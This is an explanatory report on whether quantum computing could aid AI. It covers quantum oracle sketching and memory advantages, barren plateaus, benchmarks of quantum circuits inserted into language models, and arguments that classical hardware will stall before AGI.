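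An algorithm usually needs more than one query. If it makes Q of them and the total error must stay below ε, each query may contribute only ε/Q. One query that accurate takes about NQ/ε samples, so all Q together take about

$$M \sim \frac{NQ^2}{\epsilon}$$

For a million entries, ten queries and an error of 1%, that is around ten billion samples, leaving out constant factors.

Zhao and colleagues proved that the Q² scaling is unavoidable. It comes from the rule that a probability is the square of an amplitude. In the early rounds of Grover's search, for example, the right entry's amplitude grows in proportion to the number of queries, so the chance of finding it grows with the square of that number. With random samples, the chance grows only in proportion to their number, so the number of samples needed to replace Q queries grows with Q².

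The Q² factor also eliminates any quadratic speedup. Grover's search makes about √N queries, so building those queries from samples would take about N² samples, whereas a classical computer would come across the right entry after about N samples. Oracle sketching is worthwhile only for problems with a larger quantum advantage.

### Learning to classify

Zhao and colleagues extended the method from tables of 0s and 1s to lists and tables of ordinary numbers, which lets a quantum computer run linear algebra on streamed data. One use is classification. Suppose that each of N film reviews is a list of D numbers, one for every word in the vocabulary, and that most of the numbers are zero. Each review also has a label, +1 if it is positive and −1 if it is negative. A linear classifier gives every word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a review, and predicts the label from the sign of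 the total. Training looks for the list of weights *w* that minimises

$$\|Xw - y\|^2 + \lambda\|w\|^2$$

where X is the table of reviews, y is the list of labels, and λ sets a penalty for large weights. The best weights are the solution to a set of linear equations, and a quantum computer can hold all D of them in about log₂ D qubits, as in HHL.

Reading out every weight would take around D runs, so Zhao and colleagues use a technique called classical shadows. The quantum computer prepares the state many times, measures it in randomly chosen ways, and saves the results as ordinary data. A classical program can later use this data to estimate many properties of the state. A classifier also needs the sign of each total, so their version adds a qubit that reveals the sign through interference. This produces a tiny classical model that can label any number of new reviews without the quantum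 computer.

They proved that a quantum computer whose size grows only with a power of log D can learn to classify from roughly N samples. A classical machine can't do this from the same number of samples if its memory grows as D to any power below 1, such as D⁰·⁹⁹. The proof assumes that each item has few nonzero features, the equations are well-conditioned, and new items don't fall too close to the boundary between the two labels. Similar theorems cover linear equations and dimension reduction, which summarises each item's many features in a few numbers. If the data keeps changing while the underlying rule stays the same, a classical machine without enough memory needs a number of samples that grows faster than any power of N.

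The proof of the classical limit starts with a puzzle whose clues are scattered across blocks of N samples, so that a machine has to combine notes on one block with the next. A machine with S bits of memory can carry at most S bits from block to block. M samples make about M/N blocks, so it carries at most SM/N bits in total. This must be at least $Q_C$, the number of queries that a classical algorithm would need to solve the puzzle, which gives

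$$MS \ge NQ_C$$

up to a constant. The quantum computer uses about NQ² samples, so a classical machine that gets the same number needs at least $Q_C/Q^2$ bits of memory. For the black-box problem Forrelation, Q is a small constant and $Q_C$ is nearly N. The classical machine therefore has to remember almost as much as the whole table contains. Zhao and colleagues then showed how to disguise Forrelation as a classification problem.

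This proof doesn't rely on any unproved conjecture, unlike the usual arguments for quantum speedups, and the memory advantage would remain even if BPP and BQP turned out to be equal. Its weakness is that a disguised Forrelation problem looks nothing like a collection of film reviews. The theorem rules out a low-memory classical program that works on every data set of this kind, but not one that works on the data sets people actually have.

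### Film reviews and blood cells

To see how much memory the method might save, Zhao and colleagues tested it on four real data sets, including film reviews from IMDb and gene activity in about 68,000 blood cells. They couldn't simulate the full circuits, which use almost 60 logical qubits, but they had proved that the quantum method reaches the exact solution if it gets enough samples. So they calculated that solution on a classical computer and worked out how many qubits the quantum version would need. By their formula, 50,000 reviews with a vocabulary of 100,000 words would take 53 logical qubits and one ordinary stored number, if no word appears in more than 10,000 reviews.

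For both the film reviews and the blood cells, the quantum method needed fewer than 60 logical qubits. The classical streaming algorithms, which update a model as the data arrives, needed about 10,000 times as much memory to match its performance. Methods that store all the data, including quantum ones with QRAM, needed about a million times as much. These ratios count one logical qubit as equal to one stored number, although a logical qubit takes far more hardware. Even a million times 60 is only 60 million numbers, or about half a gigabyte, which fits in the memory of a cheap phone.

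The classical methods were all general-purpose. Two learn which features matter most and track those exactly. This raised accuracy by up to seven percentage points at medium memory sizes but hardly at all at the largest. Zhao and colleagues left methods designed for a particular data set to future work. For film reviews, a short list of words like "dull" and "superb" might work quite well with very little memory.

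They also gave every method as many samples as it needed. Their bounds would imply "impractical sample counts" on real data, and in one example the quantum method would have to go through the data around 100 million times. They think the true number is lower, because a program can often get the label right without calculating the total precisely, but nobody will know until someone simulates the whole process.

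### What it would take to run

A classical computer with room for the data needs about as many steps as the quantum one, and Zhao and colleagues accept that it may be faster in practice because its gates are faster. *Exponential Quantum Memory Advantage for Late-Graph Smoothness and Spectral Estimation* (Gülbahar, 2026) gives formulas that allow a rough estimate of how slow the quantum computer could be. For a table of about a billion 0s and 1s, which would fit in 134 megabytes of ordinary memory, each rotation takes 29 operations similar to Toffoli gates, and one query with a guaranteed error of 1% takes about 2,000 samples per entry. If each gate takes 170 microseconds, as Babbush and colleagues estimated, the query would take well over a century. Better hardware would shorten this, and so would doing many of the rotations at once, which may be possible because their order mostly doesn't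 matter.

Gülbahar applies oracle sketching to sensors scattered over a disaster area. The sensors report their readings and then erase them. A map showing which sensors are neighbours arrives only afterwards, and the computer must estimate how often neighbours' readings differ. A classical machine needs memory that grows roughly with the square root of the number of sensor sites, while the quantum computer's memory grows with the logarithm. For about a trillion sites, Gülbahar extrapolates that the quantum computer would need 4,523 logical qubits and the classical one 91 megabytes. If the sensors broadcast at random, they would have to report every bit between about 330,000 and 52 million times to guarantee the result, depending on the version of the method. The advantage disappears if the map arrives first, because a classical machine can then keep only the few readings it needs.

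Markidis (2026), in *Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching*, tested the method on a small DNA problem in a classical simulation. The program had to match a short sequence to another descended from the same parent. With one query, it needed only 8,192 samples to reach 99% accuracy, although the sequences contained 16,288 overlapping four-letter pieces to sample from.

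The circuits, however, were far too deep for current machines, even the shortened ones. For an even smaller problem, with eight sequences and nine qubits, processing 1,024 samples took a circuit about 1.09 million steps deep, or more than 1,000 steps per sample. Markidis reduced the depth to between 418,000 and 962,000 by merging repeated rotations of the same amplitude. But merging requires a classical computer to process the samples and write out the circuit beforehand, so the proven memory advantage no longer applies. To keep that advantage, the quantum state has to last until the whole stream has been processed, and the computer has to accept new data in the middle of a calculation, whereas most of today's quantum computers only run jobs that users have prepared in advance.

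### Would it help to build an AGI?

Storing training data isn't a serious obstacle for AI companies. A trillion words of text take up about six terabytes, which fits on one hard drive. Oracle sketching makes more sense when data arrives too fast to store. *Unleashing the Advantage of Quantum AI*, a Quantum Frontiers blog post about the April result, gives the example of CERN's Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that produces petabytes of data an hour and may keep only one event in 100,000.

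AI companies run short of the fast memory inside AI chips. Zhao and colleagues cite an estimate that large language models were growing 410-fold every two years while memory capacity only doubled. But much of that memory holds the model's weights, and nobody has shown that oracle sketching could shrink those. Oracle sketching works for a linear classifier because the best weights solve a set of linear equations, which isn't true of a deep network. According to the blog post, the results have no immediate use for large language models.

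An AGI would also have to use what it had learned repeatedly, and measuring a quantum memory generally destroys its contents. In one problem from *Four Ways to Stream* (Voronova, 2026), a machine first reads a long string of N bits. It then receives a list that sorts all the positions into pairs, and must choose a pair and report whether its two bits match. A quantum computer can answer one such request with about log₂ N qubits, while a classical machine needs about √N bits of memory. But Voronova proved that if all the data comes first, answering *m* requests, for *m* up to √N, takes a number of qubits proportional to *m*. With a million bits, the quantum memory's advantage is therefore largely gone after about a thousand requests. If the data keeps arriving between requests, a quantum computer can rebuild its state each time and still needs few qubits. Zhao and colleagues avoid the problem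 by converting the quantum state into a classical model, but this works only when a small classical model can contain everything the task needs.

They expect the advantage to extend to differential equations, optimization and signal processing, and perhaps to problems that Tang and others have dequantized. They argue that a memory advantage can exist wherever the gap in queries is more than quadratic, even if that gap is only polynomial. The October result makes this more plausible, because a fourth-power gap is large enough. However, Chakrabarti and colleagues counted queries to stored data that an algorithm can consult repeatedly, so they haven't shown that the same problems have a memory advantage when the data arrives as a stream.

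The blog post more boldly predicts "quantum-enhanced AI overpowering classical AI". It compares quantum AI today to machine learning before deep learning, when researchers depended on methods they could analyse mathematically because they lacked the computing power to experiment. Quantum AI could develop the same way, but deep learning won people over by working well in experiments, and the equivalent experiments will have to wait for large fault-tolerant quantum computers.

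## Have quantum circuits improved any working AI model?

Quantum circuits have slightly improved a few working AI models, but probably no more than ordinary components would have. When researchers put an ordinary component of about the same size in the same place, it generally did as well or better. The circuits were small enough to simulate on an ordinary computer, so the gains didn't require a quantum computer. These experiments use short circuits that today's quantum hardware can run, unlike quantum oracle sketching, which needs a fault-tolerant machine.

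### How a variational quantum circuit learns

A variational quantum circuit contains gates with adjustable angles, which a classical program trains much as it would a neural network's weights. The quantum computer encodes an input, for example by rotating each qubit through an angle that depends on one of the input's numbers. It then applies the adjustable gates, some of which entangle the qubits, and measures them. The prediction is the average result over many runs. The classical program compares the prediction with the right answer and changes the angles to reduce the error.

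The smallest example has one qubit. Count a measured 0 as +1 and a measured 1 as −1. If the qubit starts at 0 and the computer rotates it by the input *x* and then by an adjustable angle θ, the average result is cos(*x* + θ). To improve θ, the program needs to know how this average changes with θ. It can find out by running the circuit with θ a quarter turn higher and a quarter turn lower, and halving the difference:

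$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\cos(x+\theta) = \tfrac12\left[\cos\left(x+\theta+\tfrac{\pi}{2}\right) - \cos\left(x+\theta-\tfrac{\pi}{2}\right)\right]$$

This method, the parameter-shift rule, needs two circuits for every setting, and each circuit has to run many times. Training a circuit with a million settings would take two million circuits per step. An ordinary network gets its whole gradient from one backward pass, which takes a few times as long as running the network. *Scalable Quantum Machine Learning* (Kerenidis, 2026) describes the rule as impractical for large circuits, even at 100 qubits.

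### Barren plateaus

The gradient may also be too small to measure. Suppose a circuit rotates each of *n* qubits by its own angle, and the loss is the average product of the *n* measurement results, which is cos θ₁ × cos θ₂ × … × cos θₙ. If the angles start at random, each squared sine or cosine averages ½, so the squared slope for any one angle averages 1/2ⁿ. With 50 qubits, a typical slope is about 3 × 10⁻⁸. Finding whether that slope is positive or negative would take around 10¹⁵ runs, or 36 years at a million runs a second. Researchers call this a barren plateau because the loss is almost flat nearly everywhere.

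In this example, the problem goes away if the loss depends only on the first qubit, because its slope is then −sin θ₁ however many other qubits there are. But then the other 49 qubits don't affect the loss, so a classical computer can get the same answer by simulating one qubit. Cerezo, Larocca and colleagues (2023) argue in *Does provable absence of barren plateaus imply classical simulability?* that something similar is true of most circuits designed to avoid barren plateaus.

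The average result can be treated as the overlap between the input state and the measurement traced back through the circuit's gates. For *n* qubits, each is described by a list of 4ⁿ numbers, and two lists that long usually have almost no overlap, whatever the circuit's settings. A circuit can avoid this if the traced-back measurement stays within a small part of the space of possible lists, but a classical program can then track that part and ignore the rest.

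If 100 qubits in a line pass through five layers of gates that each act on two neighbours, at most ten qubits can affect the final measurement of any one qubit. A classical program therefore needs to simulate only those ten to predict the result. Cerezo and colleagues found a small subspace and a way to simulate it for each of the 11 types of circuit they examined. The program sometimes needs a quantum computer to measure the input state first, but it can then do the training without one.

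### Can a circuit be trainable and hard to simulate?

The argument rests on examples, and its proponents list several possible exceptions. A circuit that starts near a good solution might have large gradients even if nobody can prove it. A classical simulation might run in polynomial time but still be slower than a quantum computer. A classical computer might be able to train a circuit but not draw samples from it. Cerezo and colleagues constructed a circuit that has no barren plateau and that classical computers cannot simulate efficiently under a cryptographic assumption, though they call it highly contrived.

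Later work has mostly found the same tension. *Structure makes quantum circuits trainable* (2026) explains that a circuit without a barren plateau isn't necessarily easy to simulate, but all of its own plateau-free examples are. *Research progress on quantum neural networks and quantum machine learning* (2026) describes the known exceptions as artificial circuits with no practical use in machine learning. *Quantum Machine Learning for Industrial Applications* (2026) aims instead for a polynomial advantage, which would have to be more than quadratic to outweigh the overhead of error correction.

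Kerenidis, who co-invented the quantum recommendation algorithm that Tang dequantized, proposes a circuit that moves *k* particles among *n* qubits. Its gradients shrink only as a power of *n*, so it has no barren plateau. The best known classical way to sample from it takes time exponential in *k*. With 100 particles, answering one query classically takes about 10¹⁵ operations, or at least a few seconds on an A100 chip. He also reduces the number of circuits per training step from 4*n*² to 4*kn*, which for 400 qubits and 100 particles is a reduction from 640,000 to 160,000.

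This is a serious but limited answer to the objection. A classical computer can still calculate the simple averages that the training uses, so only sampling from the circuit is hard. That fits one of the exceptions Cerezo and colleagues allowed. Kerenidis also says theory can't establish whether the functions such a circuit learns are useful on real tasks.

### Tests against ordinary models

Researchers usually test variational circuits by simulating them on small data sets, and many report that the quantum model does better than a classical one. In *Better than classical?*, Bowles, Ahmed and Schuld (2024) looked at 55 papers on quantum machine learning that used the word "outperform". About 40% claimed that a quantum model had beaten a classical one, and only three found that it hadn't.

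Selective reporting can produce this pattern without dishonesty. Suppose classical models average 65% accuracy and quantum models 55%. If 100 researchers each try 20 quantum designs and publish only their best, the published quantum results will average about 74%.

The three researchers, who worked at the quantum computing company Xanadu, ran their own comparison of 12 well-known quantum models with standard classical models on 160 data sets, using up to 18 simulated qubits. The classical models did better overall. Removing the entangling gates from the quantum models often made no difference or helped, although it hurt two of the better ones. Hybrid models, such as neural networks with a quantum layer, performed about as well as the classical models they were built on.

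Some of the quantum models were kernel methods. A kernel is a formula for how similar two items are, and a support vector machine uses one to label a new item *x* by a weighted vote of its training examples:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_i\, k(x, x_i), \qquad k(x, x_i) = |\langle\phi(x)|\phi(x_i)\rangle|^2$$

Here αᵢ is the weight of training example *xᵢ*. The second formula defines a quantum kernel, which encodes each item as a quantum state φ and measures the overlap between two states. The overlap is 1 for identical states and 0 for states that a measurement can always tell apart. *Optimal algorithmic complexity of inference in quantum kernel methods* (Gil-Fuster, Shin and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 proof that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, quantum kernels can learn some functions that classical methods can't. But the learning problem in that proof comes from number theory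 and doesn't resemble everyday data.

On ordinary data, adding qubits tends to make all the overlaps nearly zero, much as a barren plateau flattens the loss. Scaling down the inputs avoids this but also makes the quantum kernel behave much like a standard classical one. In *Matched but Not Better*, Siraj, Habib and Ruban (2026) found this similarity on six medical data sets when they compared a simulated four-qubit kernel with a classical kernel in the same support vector machine. They scored each model by the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The quantum model scored 0.006 lower on average, too small a difference to matter, and a kernel without entanglement did just as well.

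Small mistakes can change such results. When Siraj and colleagues didn't tune the scale of the inputs, the quantum model did little better than chance. An earlier version of their program had this fault, and its "entangling" gates didn't create any entanglement. They also found that simulating noise and a limit of 1,024 measurements per overlap reduced the score by 0.054, mostly because of the limit.

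*Quantum vs. Classical Machine Learning* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared seven pairs of models of roughly similar size, again in simulation. The classical model was more accurate in every classification pair and won more often in both decision-making tasks. Some quantum models raised fewer false alarms. For example, 90% of one quantum image model's positive answers were right, compared with 85% for its classical partner, but it missed more of the actual positives.

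Some evidence favours quantum models. *Do We Really Need Quantum Machine Learning?* (2026) reports that they beat classical models at recognising handwritten digits, by a margin that grew with the number of features or examples. The images come from MNIST, a standard collection that is hard to use for a fair comparison of quantum and classical models. Bowles and colleagues point out that researchers often shrink the images to fit a few qubits. At 4 × 4 pixels, 70% of the test images also appear in the training set.

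### Quantum parts inside language models

In *Multi-head Quantum Neural Networks* (2026), Amoussou, Aizpurua and colleagues at Multiverse Computing and several universities put quantum circuits inside much larger models. They removed some of the 48 blocks of Qwen3-30B, a language model with 30 billion parameters, and trained a small quantum module to replace them. The module splits the model's 2,048 internal numbers among 32 separate circuits of eight qubits each. Only 1,920 of the module's 145,281 parameters are settings of the trainable gates. About 90% belong to a classical readout that converts the measurements into numbers for the next block.

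One module replaced eight consecutive blocks, or 16% of the model's parameters, and the model predicted text almost as well as before. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 8.67 to 8.75. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens (words or pieces of words). When the module replaced only one, two or four blocks, perplexity fell below the original model's, but the module had received extra training and the original model hadn't. The eight blocks were also among the least important in the model.

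The researchers therefore tried replacing a single block that matters much more:

| What replaced the block | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Original block left in place | 8.67 |
| Nothing | 11.94 |
| Full quantum module | 9.23 |
| Module with no entanglement | 8.99 |
| Module with its circuit frozen at random settings | 9.08 |
| Ordinary neural network of the same size | 9.01 |

The ordinary network's score is an average over three training runs, and the full quantum module averaged 9.31 over the same number. The other trained results each come from one run, so their exact order may be due to chance. But the module worked at least as well without entanglement or a trained circuit, probably because the classical readout can do most of the learning. The ordinary network also did better in nearly all the tests with several blocks.

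Amoussou and colleagues trained the module in simulation and then ran its circuits on a 156-qubit IBM processor. With eight blocks replaced, the model chose the same next token as the original at all 15 positions in a short test reply to one prompt and at 13 of 15 in a reply to the other. Measuring perplexity on the hardware would have taken about a million jobs of a minute and a half each, or nearly three years. The researchers do not claim a quantum advantage.

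*Quantum-enhanced Large Language Models on Quantum Hardware via Cayley Unitary Adapters* (Aizpurua, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes adding quantum circuits to an existing model without removing anything. At one point in Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers divided 4,096 internal numbers into groups of four. Each group fits into the four amplitudes of two qubits, and a trained gate with six parameters rotates it. The 1,024 gates have 6,144 parameters in total. Measurements reveal only the sizes of the resulting amplitudes, so a classical program restores their signs using the signs of the input.

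Perplexity improved by 1.4%, from 8.877 to 8.752. Scores on general-knowledge tests barely changed, although the researchers found individual questions that only the altered model answered correctly. Some of the perplexity gain may come from the extra training, because 22% of the data used to train the gates was Wikipedia and the perplexity test also uses Wikipedia text. The researchers calculated perplexity in simulation and ran only a few replies on IBM hardware, where processing one token took about three minutes. An ordinary chip can do the same 1,024 small rotations almost instantly.

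Aizpurua and colleagues didn't test an ordinary component with only 6,144 parameters on Llama. A much larger one, with 16.8 million, improved perplexity by 3.3%. They did test many sizes on SmolLM2, a much smaller model that they had first compressed. They emphasise that quantum-compatible blocks came close to ordinary ones while using half as many parameters. But at similar parameter counts the ordinary blocks did better, reaching a perplexity of 30.15 with 17.5 million parameters, compared with 31.25 for quantum-compatible blocks with 20.8 million. The 31.25 result comes from a simulation without noise. With the simulated noise of current hardware, using three qubits per block instead of two was enough to raise perplexity 35-fold and turn the text into nonsense.

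The most favourable accuracy result comes from IonQ, which builds trapped-ion quantum computers. *Measuring Accuracy and Energy-to-Solution of Quantum Fine-Tuning of Foundational AI Models* (Knitter, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a film-review classifier in which a classical language model turns each review into a list of numbers and a quantum circuit classifies it as positive or negative. The team trained circuits of 10 to 18 qubits in simulation and ran them on IonQ's hardware. The 18-qubit circuit, with 63 two-qubit gates, classified 91.2% of 250 test reviews correctly, compared with 89.6% for a support vector machine, the better of two classical methods.

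That difference amounts to about four reviews, and the standard error is 1.8 percentage points. The researchers also used the test reviews to choose the settings of their noise filter. Without the filter, the score was 90.8%. Their headline figure, a 24% reduction in errors, comes from noiseless simulation, and the best reduction on hardware was about 16%. They compared the circuit with a support vector machine and logistic regression, but not with a small neural network of the same size, so the improvement may not come from the quantum part.

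Knitter and colleagues also measured energy use on circuits of 10 to 28 qubits. The quantum computer's energy use grew in proportion to the number of qubits, while a GPU simulating the circuit used roughly twice as much energy with each added qubit. They extrapolate that the two would be equal at around 34 qubits. They acknowledge that better simulation methods exist for such short circuits, though they expect quantum hardware to use less energy than those as well. But classifying film reviews doesn't require simulating a quantum circuit at all. Logistic regression was 89.1% accurate, and it needs only about one multiplication for each number in its input.

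### What would count as an advantage?

Researchers have no standard test for whether a quantum circuit improves an AI model. *Quantum Circuit-Based Learning Models* (2026) found that some studies compare a hybrid with a separate classical model, while others replace or remove the quantum part. Siraj and colleagues propose a checklist for medical studies that would work well in other fields. Under this checklist, researchers compare the quantum model with at least four classical models given the same inputs and as much tuning, and with a version of the quantum model without entanglement. They repeat the tests on the same data splits, include noise and a realistic number of measurements, and report the full running cost.

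For a language model, the comparisons should include the original model with the same extra training and a version with an ordinary component of the same size in place of the quantum one. The quantum version would have to beat them all by more than the variation between training runs. Any claim about speed or energy should compare it with the fastest or most energy-efficient classical method that does the task equally well.

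A quantum part could pass all of these tests and still not need quantum hardware, if an ordinary computer can simulate it efficiently. A real advantage would therefore need a larger circuit, which would be much harder to train. All three language-model teams trained their circuits in simulation, which stops being practical at about the size where an advantage becomes possible. Beyond that size, researchers would have to train on quantum hardware, running two circuits for each adjustable setting, or find useful circuits that a classical computer can train but not run.

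## Will ordinary computing run out before AGI, and would quantum computers be ready?

Ordinary computing probably won't run out before AGI, and if it did, quantum computers wouldn't be ready to replace it. The worry is still reasonable, because chips can't shrink forever, power stations take years to build, and AI uses more chips and electricity every year. If classical hardware stops improving before anyone builds an AGI, something else will have to supply the missing computing power, and some people expect that to be quantum computers.

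The premises of this argument are that AI on classical hardware will stall short of AGI and that quantum computers can then take over. The argument doesn't depend on any special theory of logic or the brain.

### Who makes the argument

Dronic (2017), in *A path to AI*, inferred from the history of neural networks that the next major breakthrough in AI would need a breakthrough in hardware. Many of the algorithms date from the 1970s and 1980s, but they gave impressive results only once researchers had GPUs and very large data sets. Dronic expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2021, and compared stacking them in layers to stacking vacuum tubes in the 1950s, which didn't start a new era of computing. He suggested quantum computing as one of the alternatives.

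Chipmakers have kept packing transistors more densely since 2021. The next major breakthrough in AI came the same year as Dronic's paper, when Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The transformer was a new algorithm, and they trained it on ordinary GPUs.

Peter Chapman, then CEO of the quantum computer company IonQ, made a bolder claim in 2020. "It's likely Strong AI isn't classical, it's quantum mechanical as well," he said, according to The Quantum Insider's *IonQ CEO*. (Strong AI was his term for AGI.) He argued that the brain works by chemistry as well as electricity, and that classical computers couldn't simulate the chemistry inside a neuron even after a million years of Moore's law, the trend for chips to hold ever more transistors. He also said artificial neural networks had had "very limited success".

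Chapman was saying that only a quantum computer could simulate a brain, not that the brain itself computes with qubits. But a typical cell contains around 100 trillion atoms, and tracking them all would take at least that many logical qubits. An AGI also wouldn't have to copy the brain's molecules. The neural networks that Chapman thought had achieved so little now do a good deal of intellectual work. In the same interview, he admitted that he hadn't spent enough time on quantum machine learning to understand it well.

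Tim Dettmers gives a more detailed argument, and he has no quantum computers to sell. He is an AI researcher who specialises in making large models run efficiently on GPUs. In a forum comment from his time as a PhD student, tim_dettmers wrote that AGI would be "physically impossible with classical computers". His reasons were mostly about hardware:

- Nobody can build structures smaller than atoms, and smaller structures have more manufacturing defects.
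- A given area of chip can shed only so much heat.
- Fast on-chip memory doesn't keep its speed as it gets larger.
- Signals can't travel faster than light, so in a very large cluster the chips spend more and more time waiting for one another.

He thought another 100-fold improvement was realistic and anything more was wishful thinking. The brain fits in far more computing than any chip could and runs on about 20 watts.

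Dettmers called quantum computing "the only real possibility that I see". He relied on Neven's law, named after the head of Google's quantum laboratory, which holds that the power of quantum computers grows doubly exponentially, as in 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536, rather than by ordinary doubling, as in 2, 4, 8, 16, 32. If error correction didn't take too many resources, he expected quantum computers to overtake classical ones in 2035 and to be vastly more powerful by 2037. Even then, he worried that nobody could feed them data fast enough.

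Neven's law is a poor guide to AI because it measures a quantum computer's power by how much work a classical computer would need to simulate it. Each extra qubit roughly doubles that work, so if the number of good qubits doubles at a steady rate, the work grows doubly exponentially. But a 60-qubit machine may be a thousand times harder to simulate than a 50-qubit one without being any better at writing software.

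Dettmers's forecast also depends a lot on his definition of AGI as a system that never makes "silly" mistakes. He said that if AGI only had to solve problems better than people on average, his forecast would be close to a colleague's and no longer very different from everyone else's. The definition used here is closer to that looser standard.

The newest version of the argument is about energy. In November 2026 Andrew Dzurak, who founded the Australian quantum computing company Diraq, told AFP that quantum computers could curb the energy demands of AI data centres. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Quantum Could Solve AI Energy Drain, Says Tech Founder* (2026) reports that Diraq was testing a small silicon-based machine in a commercial data centre in Sydney. According to Welingelichte Kringen's *Quantumcomputer verbruikt minder dan 20 kilowatt en moet AI-datacenters zuiniger maken* (2026), the machine draws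 less than 20 kilowatts and is supposed to make AI computing more energy-efficient within five years.

The quantum computer that Diraq plans to deploy at Equinix's Sydney data centre has eight qubits (The Datatech Times, *Diraq to deploy silicon spin quantum computer at Equinix Sydney*, 2026). A classical computer can store the state of eight qubits in four kilobytes, so the quantum computer can't take over any of the data centre's work yet.

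A low-power machine can still use a lot of energy if it is slow, because it has to run for longer. Hoefler and colleagues' hypothetical quantum computer does 10,500 multiplications a second. If it ran on 20 kilowatts, each multiplication would use about two joules. An A100 GPU, which draws around 400 watts, uses about two trillionths of a joule for each one. The quantum computer would therefore save energy only on tasks where it needed about a trillion times fewer steps than the GPU.

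### What Dettmers says now

In his December 2025 essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Dettmers still says that classical hardware is near its limits, but he doesn't mention quantum computing. It isn't clear whether he has given up on it or just left it out.

The essay's main point is that calculating has become easy while moving data has not. A chip can calculate only as fast as its memory supplies numbers, and bigger memories are slower because the data is further away. He thinks that GPUs reached their best performance for the money around 2018 and have since relied on tricks that work only once. One was to store numbers less precisely, in 8 bits instead of 16 and then in 4. A 4-bit number can take only 16 different values, so there is little room to go lower. He expects improvements in how chips are combined into larger systems to run out in 2026 or 2027, and thinks the strategy of building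 ever larger models has "maybe one, maybe two more years" left.

Dettmers now says AGI will never happen, partly because he thinks a true AGI would also have to do physical work. Robots need data from the physical world, which he considers too expensive to collect. If he is right, a quantum computer wouldn't help, because it can't make the data cheaper to collect.

He doesn't dismiss AI in general. In January 2026 he wrote that AI agents should produce more than 90% of code and text, and that an AI model had written over 95% of *Why AGI Will Not Happen* from his dictated thoughts.

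Dan Fu of the AI company Together AI debated the essay with him in the podcast episode *The End of GPU Scaling?*. Fu argued that AI programs don't fully use existing chips, and that models lag behind hardware, so the latest models don't yet show what the latest chips can do. The gain from using chips more fully is limited, since a program that uses 40% of a chip's theoretical speed could become at most 2.5 times faster. AI could still improve for some time after chips stop improving, though neither point shows that chips will keep improving.

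### Has progress slowed?

If AI were running out of computing power, its abilities should be improving more slowly. The evaluation group METR measures these abilities by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model can complete about half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months on mostly software tasks. It was about an hour in March 2025. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks with checkable answers.

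Time horizons grew more slowly between 2019 and 2025, doubling a little less than twice a year, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). In January, Cotra, who works at METR, guessed that the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. By March she thought this was much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours (with an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours).

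The individual time horizons are less reliable than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. The claim that AI is about to stall concerns the trend.

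Models do much worse on tasks that need judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR rates newer models' test designs "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

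This weakness seems to come from a lack of feedback rather than a shortage of computing power. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. That is easiest when a computer can check the answer automatically, for example by running a program's tests. Nobody can quickly check whether a research direction was a good choice, and a quantum computer wouldn't supply that missing feedback.

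The mathematical results of 2026 are also hard to reconcile with a stall. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported that month that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, or about a century of work for a single agent. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also produced with AI, followed in November. These efforts needed many classical chips but no quantum computer.

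The Navier–Stokes result also weakens Dettmers's point about large clusters. Chips training one model together have to exchange data constantly, whereas agents trying different approaches to a proof can mostly work alone. Dettmers thinks most tasks can't be split up this way, and he may be right, but AI research itself involves many experiments that can run side by side.

For a heavily redacted report on Anthropic, METR looked for signs of a limit and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the speed-up.

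Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, agrees that a shortage of computing power hasn't held research back so far, but thinks it still could. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and the benefits of some ideas may appear only in models larger than any trained so far. This worry is more plausible than Dettmers's hard limit, but such a shortage would slow progress rather than stop it.

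These questions matter only to people who think AGI is still to come, because those who count GPT-6 Astra as AGI already have an example of it running on classical chips.

### Cheaper AI without better chips

The argument from exhaustion assumes that better AI has to come from better hardware. Roodman and Bye (2026), who work with the research group Epoch AI, give good evidence in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that most of the recent savings came from sources other than hardware. They found that the lowest cost of reaching a fixed score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell 13-fold a year.

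In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

Roodman and Bye say that this is six times faster than the fall in the price of computing power. They are comparing rates of exponential decline, so the figures can be separated:

$$\frac{\ln 13}{6} \approx 0.43, \qquad e^{0.43} \approx 1.5$$

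Computing power became about 1.5 times cheaper each year. The remaining factor of more than eight came from everything else, including better training methods, smaller models, more efficient software and probably price competition. If chips had stopped improving, the cost of a given score might still have fallen about eightfold a year, at least while the other improvements lasted.

The low price also limits how much energy each answer could have used. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, four hundredths of a cent buys four watt-hours, so unless OpenAI was selling at a loss, answering one of those science questions took no more electricity than that. A human brain running on 20 watts uses the same amount in 12 minutes, a reasonable time for a specialist to spend on such a question. This comparison leaves out the energy used in training, but people take years to train too. On at least this kind of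 task, the brain's enormous advantage in efficiency seems to have mostly disappeared.

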